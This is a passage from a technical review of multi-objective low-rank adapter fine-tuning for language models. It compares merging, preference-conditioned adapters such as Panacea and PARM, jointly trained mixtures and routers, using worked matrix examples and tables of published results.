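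A result in the first row would need another check, since extra rank can also make training easier. The researchers could retrain the rank-r adapter for longer and with a method such as Ortho-LoRA or RACO. If its front then matched the rank-kr adapter's front, the smaller adapter had enough capacity.

Researchers could also test objectives with a known amount of conflict by taking one preference dataset and creating a second objective with the labels reversed for certain topics. If a share p of the labels is reversed, the two average scores used for the summaries can add up to at most 2 − p. With p = 0, the objectives are identical, so any trade-off between them must be an artefact of training or measurement. Raising p while keeping the data and adapter fixed would show how conflict alone affects the front.

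With two objectives, five preference vectors, three learning rates and three random seeds, the experiment would take 153 training runs. Plaut reports 20 GPU-hours for each of his runs, so at that rate the experiment would take about 130 GPU-days, a third of what his study used. The full fine-tuning runs would take more GPU time and far more memory. Full fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion parameters would need only about 16 GB by the usual rule of thumb, but larger models may have more room for several objectives at the same rank.

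## Giving objectives separate, merged or conditioned adapters

A joint adapter fixes one trade-off between objectives, so an operator who wants a cautious assistant for children and a more forthcoming one for chemists would have to train two adapters. If each objective has some parameters of its own, the operator can choose the preference vector after training. Researchers have tried merging separately trained adapters, conditioning one adapter on the preference vector, and adding a router that selects among adapters.

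### Merging separately trained adapters

Training one model for every preference vector soon becomes impractical. With two objectives and steps of 0.1, there are 11 vectors. With ten objectives and steps of 0.25, there are 715. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training only one model per objective, all from the same pretrained weights. The operator then mixes their weights:

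θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_kθ_k

Trying a different preference vector takes no further training, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

The method relies on two hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. The second, stronger one is that the merged models form the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues argue that starting from the same pretrained model keeps the separate models close enough for merging to work. Their proof covers quadratic rewards whose curvatures are aligned, and even in that case the hypotheses hold only approximately.

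The language experiments used LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, trained with PPO. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The merged models scored above the straight line between the two separately trained models, and their front resembled the one from joint training at several preference vectors. The area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for joint training. On Reddit summaries, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for joint training. In most of the other language tasks, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so the objectives were unlikely to conflict.

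Personalised soups (Jang and colleagues, 2023) also merge models after training. They use hand-written prompts to express yes-or-no preferences on each reward, according to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Averaging products or factors

With LoRA, "averaging the weights" could mean two different calculations. Averaging the products gives w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂, whose rank can reach 2r, or kr for k adapters. Averaging B and A separately and then multiplying gives

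(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

This matrix has rank at most r and contains cross terms that connect one adapter's inputs to the other's outputs.

Take the pair of objectives from the earlier matrix example, where one needs the first input turned into (3, 0) and the other needs the second input turned into (0, 1). Separate rank-1 adapters can each do this perfectly, with b₁ = (1, 0), a₁ = (3, 0), b₂ = (0, 1) and a₂ = (0, 1). Here are the two averages at equal weights, and the plain sum:

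```
 average of          average of          sum of
 products            factors             products

  1.5   0             0.75  0.25           3   0
   0   0.5            0.75  0.25           0   1

 rank 2              rank 1              rank 2
 errors 2.25, 0.25   errors 5.63, 0.63   errors 0, 0
```

With no adapter, the errors would be 9 and 1. Averaging the factors is worse even than the best rank-1 compromise between the objectives, which has errors of 4.5 and 0.5.

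For two adapters, the first average minus the second is w₁w₂(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂). The two are therefore equal if the adapters have the same A or the same B. Starting both adapters from the same random A would help, as long as A changes little in training. Without such alignment, the average of factors is partly arbitrary. For example, reversing the signs of both B and A leaves an adapter's product unchanged, but averaging the reversed factors with the originals gives zero.

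### What averaging loses

In the example, the average of products satisfies the first hypothesis but not the second. Its error on objective 1 is 2.25, which is lower than 4.5, the average of the separate adapters' errors of 0 and 9. But it is far from the Pareto front, since the sum of the same two products has no error. Weights that add up to 1 scale down each adapter, even when the objectives are compatible.

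Directly opposed objectives are easier to merge in this simple setting. If one objective needs the output u and the other needs −u for the same input, any weighted average of the two updates gives a compromise on the Pareto front. Strong conflict alone therefore need not make linear merging fail. A real network has many layers, though, and its output may not change linearly with its weights.

*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives enough results to check the hypotheses on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GenEval tests whether the right objects appear in the right places, PickScore predicts human preference, and OCR measures whether text in the image is legible. The fifth row is the average of the three rows above it.

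| Training | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| GenEval only | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 |
| PickScore only | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 |
| OCR only | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.79 | 22.34 | 0.768 |
| The three adapters, merged once | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| Joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |
| Merged four times | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |

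Merging once gave scores close to the average of the separate scores, slightly better on OCR and slightly worse on PickScore. Joint training reached nearly the best score on both GenEval and OCR, so the two objectives are compatible, and the merged model's losses on them must come from the merging.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train one rank-8 adapter for each of these objectives on Alpaca-7B, then either merged the weights or ran both models and mixed their predictions for each token. They scored each front by its hypervolume, which is the area between the front and a fixed poor result, so larger is better. Merging weights gave 69.8 and mixing predictions gave 90.0. The separately trained models supported better trade-offs than merging could reach, but mixing predictions requires running every model for every token.

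### Merging repeatedly

MapReduce LoRA, the method in the last row of the image table, merges adapters in repeated rounds. Each round trains one adapter per reward, averages them and adds the result to the base model. The next round trains new adapters from the updated model. In the matrix example, each round of averaging products would halve the remaining distance to both targets, so the squared errors would fall from 9 and 1 to 2.25 and 0.25, then to 0.56 and 0.06.

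The image table overstates the benefit of repeated merging, because the later rounds added training. The GenEval adapters trained for 7,400 steps in total, against 4,100 before the first merge. But Chen and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 10 merges with the same total number of steps. Ten merges beat one by 11.8% on GenEval, 1.6% on PickScore and 10.7% on OCR, but beat four by about 1% or less on all three.

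Repeated merging also raises the maximum rank of the total update. With three rank-32 adapters, averaging their matrix products allows a rank of up to 96 after one merge and 384 after four. The pseudocode appears to average the adapters' parameters before adding them to the model, which would limit these ranks to 32 and 128. Either way, the comparison with a fixed number of steps doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of extra capacity. A single joint adapter of rank 128 or 384 would be a useful control.

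Chen and colleagues claim to prove that the process converges to a stationary point of the average reward. They assume that merging stops changing the model exactly at those stationary points, which isn't true in general. Suppose one objective has an error of 10(1 − t)² and another has an error of t². Their total error is lowest at t = 0.91. If each round trains both adapters fully, they end at t = 1 and t = 0, and every merge returns to t = 0.5. Shorter rounds come closer to the lowest total error.

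Most of the experiments concern images and video. On HunyuanVideo, a video generator, three merges raised visual quality from 3.25 to 4.81 and motion quality from 0.95 to 1.81. Both scores were higher than those of the adapters trained for one reward. On Stable Diffusion, all five rewards improved when used together, but reaching similar levels on the original three took 1.66 times as many steps.

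For language, Chen and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and to act as a helpful and harmless assistant. On both tasks, three merges gave a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and Bone Soup, a method that trains each model on a mixture of rewards before merging. They report gains of 43.4% in helpfulness and 136.7% in harmlessness. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is usually arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every score would change the percentages without changing any of the model's answers.

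### Putting the preference vector into the adapter

Merging uses preference vectors that the models never met in training. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, train one adapter on many vectors instead. They start from AdaLoRA's form, in which a diagonal matrix sits between two trained matrices, and reserve one diagonal entry per objective for the preference vector. With eight shared directions and two objectives, the update is

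ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ + s(w₁u₉v₉ᵀ + w₂u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ),

leaving out a constant. Training adjusts everything except w₁ and w₂. At each step, the program draws a random preference vector, inserts it into every adapted matrix and trains on the loss weighted by the same vector. The scale s is separate for each matrix and turned out to be essential. Fixing it anywhere between 1 and 0.00001 gave much worse fronts.

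Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with rewarded soups. These are the hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row:

| Objectives | Training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 1) | Reward models | 517 | 915 |
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 2) | Reward models | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 2) | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Reward models | 13,519 | 17,097 |
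| Helpful, harmless, concise | DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three answer styles | SFT | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Ten answer styles | SFT | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The merging baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be. It averages the left, diagonal and right matrices separately before multiplying them, according to the paper's appendix. At a weight of 0.25, each adapter's own product is therefore weighted by 1/64 instead of 1/4, and cross terms make up the rest. Averaging the products instead might have narrowed the gap considerably.

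On the Llama 1 task, Panacea also beat eleven models that Zhong and colleagues trained for one preference vector each. They had expected these models to be an upper bound, and they suggest that learning about one trade-off helps with the others. Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the separate models' lower scores, since their adapters had rank 9 and Panacea's had rank 10.

The Panacea paper does not report results for different numbers of shared directions, which stayed at eight throughout. In preliminary tests, a rank-4 adapter of this type performed about as well as full fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B. The theorem that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front assumes an adapter able to reach the best result for every preference vector, so it does not show how much rank is enough. The ten-objective test is also an easy one, because Llama 3 could already write in the styles tested, which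 included humorous, formal and philosophical. It had generated the training answers itself when prompted for each style.

Conditional Language Policy (Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a more general framework for training a model on changing preference vectors. One version puts the preference weights in the prompt, and another mixes parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes the framework as conditioning the attention layers, which keeps the number of parameters low. In Panacea's ablations, conditioning only the attention matrices or only the MLP matrices worked about as well as conditioning both, but conditioning only the last ten layers worked less well.

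### A small matrix between B and A

PARM leaves the main model untouched and trains a separate reward model to steer it. The reward model is itself a language model. At each token, the main model's probabilities are multiplied by the reward model's, raised to a chosen power. The reward model's adapter has the form B·M(w)·A, where M(w) is an r × r matrix that depends on the preference vector w. (The paper writes W(α) for M(w).)

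Lin and colleagues prove that if B and A both have rank r, the r² products of a column of B with a row of A are linearly independent. Changing M while B and A stay fixed can therefore move the update in r² independent directions, compared with r directions when only the matching pairs are weighted, as in BA. At rank 2, M weights four products (b₁a₁, b₁a₂, b₂a₁ and b₂a₂), while BA uses only b₁a₁ and b₂a₂.

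They conclude that this form is more expressive than plain LoRA, but the conclusion holds only while B and A stay fixed. For any one preference vector, BM is just another matrix with r columns, so a plain rank-r adapter can represent the same update. The possible advantage is in how the update changes with the preferences. PARM splits M into a shared block and a block that depends on w through a linear layer:

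M(w) = M₁ for the shared part, and w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ for the rest.

With two objectives, changing the preference vector still moves the second block along a single line. PARM therefore amounts to jointly training several adapters that share the outer matrices B and A, and merging their products.

An ablation on helpfulness and harmlessness kept the total rank at 8 and the parameter count nearly constant. The mean inner product sums the rewards, each weighted by preference, so it rises when the model scores well on what the user asked for.

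| Adapter | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea's design | 101.8 | 1.62 |
| PARM, no shared directions | 104.4 | 2.38 |
| PARM, 4 shared and 4 preference-dependent | 113.4 | 2.59 |

The middle version has the most freedom in M, with 128 trained numbers per matrix against 48 in the last version. It still had a lower hypervolume than the last version, so sharing directions seems to have helped more than flexibility. Lin and colleagues did not vary the total rank.

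They also compared PARM with GenARM, which trains a separate reward model for each objective and combines their predictions. With a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model steering Llama-2-7B-Chat towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, PARM's hypervolume was 82.1 and GenARM's was 44.4. PARM had 1.53 million trained parameters, compared with 4.59 million for GenARM. Generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM and 48 with GenARM. This speedup is well short of the threefold one you would expect from the paper's argument, because both methods also run the main model.

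### Capacity or conditioning

PARM beat GenARM with a third of the parameters, so extra storage can't explain its advantage. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) run a more direct test in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, uses the same weighted sum of products as merging, w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂, but trains both adapters together with a version of GRPO. Each preference vector sets both the adapter mixture that generates the answers and the weights on the rewards for those answers. Every adapter with a non-zero weight learns from all the rewards.

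On Qwen3.5-9B, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874, compared with 0.776 for the best competing method, which put the preference vector in the prompt. Moving LambdaMix's weights from one extreme to the other changed helpfulness by 1.93 points and harmlessness by 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for the prompt method. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while a model trained only for equal weights scored 5.04 and 7.75. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because two adapters of the same rank can together make an update of twice that rank.

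Karouzos and Aletras also kept the two adapters and their starting values the same and changed only the training. Varying the mixture and the reward weights together gave a higher hypervolume and wider ranges of scores than fixing either one. Since the adapters were the same size, this gain must have come from the training. Standardising each reward before weighting it, another training choice, accounted for 0.025 of the hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B. These experiments don't show whether a higher rank would also have helped.

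### Choosing adapters with a router

A mixture-of-experts adapter has several pairs BᵢAᵢ and a router, a small trained network that decides how much each pair contributes. In the usual form, the update for an input x is

g₁(x)B₁A₁ + g₂(x)B₂A₂ + … + g_k(x)B_kA_k,

and the weights g change from one input to the next. One expert could handle medical questions and another could handle jokes. A single preference vector can't do this, because it applies the same mixture to every input. But the router has to recognise the difference, and two requests that look alike may get the same experts even if they need different answers.

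HoE, a hierarchical mixture of experts by Li and colleagues, applies routing to preferences. Karouzos and Aletras adapted it to choose among a helpfulness adapter, a harmlessness adapter and a merged version of the two. It had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B but a lower one on the three Qwen models. HoE also had a router and a third expert, so its higher hypervolume on Olmo doesn't show that routing helps at equal size. A fairer control for k experts of rank r would be a joint adapter of rank kr, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Any advantage the router still had over that adapter would have to come from adjusting the mixture to the input or from easier training.

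The designs also train different numbers of parameters. This table gives the number for one 4096 × 4096 matrix, assuming rank-8 adapters for merging and routing, eight shared directions in Panacea, and four shared and four preference-dependent directions in PARM. The router is a single linear layer.

| Design | Training | Parameters, 2 objectives | Parameters, 10 objectives | When generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
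| Rewarded soups | One run per objective | 131,072 | 655,360 | One merged model |
| LambdaMix | One joint run | 131,072 | 655,360 | One merged model |
| Panacea | One joint run | 81,929 | 147,465 | One merged model |
| PARM | One joint run | 65,584 | 65,712 | Main model and reward model |
| Router | Experts and router | 139,264 | 696,320 | Separate adapters, chosen for each input |

Panacea and PARM grow slowly because each new objective adds only one direction or one small matrix. They would therefore probably be the first to run out of capacity if every objective needed many directions of its own.

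A merged model serves only one preference vector. If users choose different vectors, the operator has to store several merged copies or keep the adapters separate. Each separate rank-8 adapter on this matrix adds about 0.4% to its multiplications, so ten add about 4%. The delay can grow by more than these percentages, and He and colleagues note that the overhead of unmerged adapters is most noticeable on a single graphics processor.
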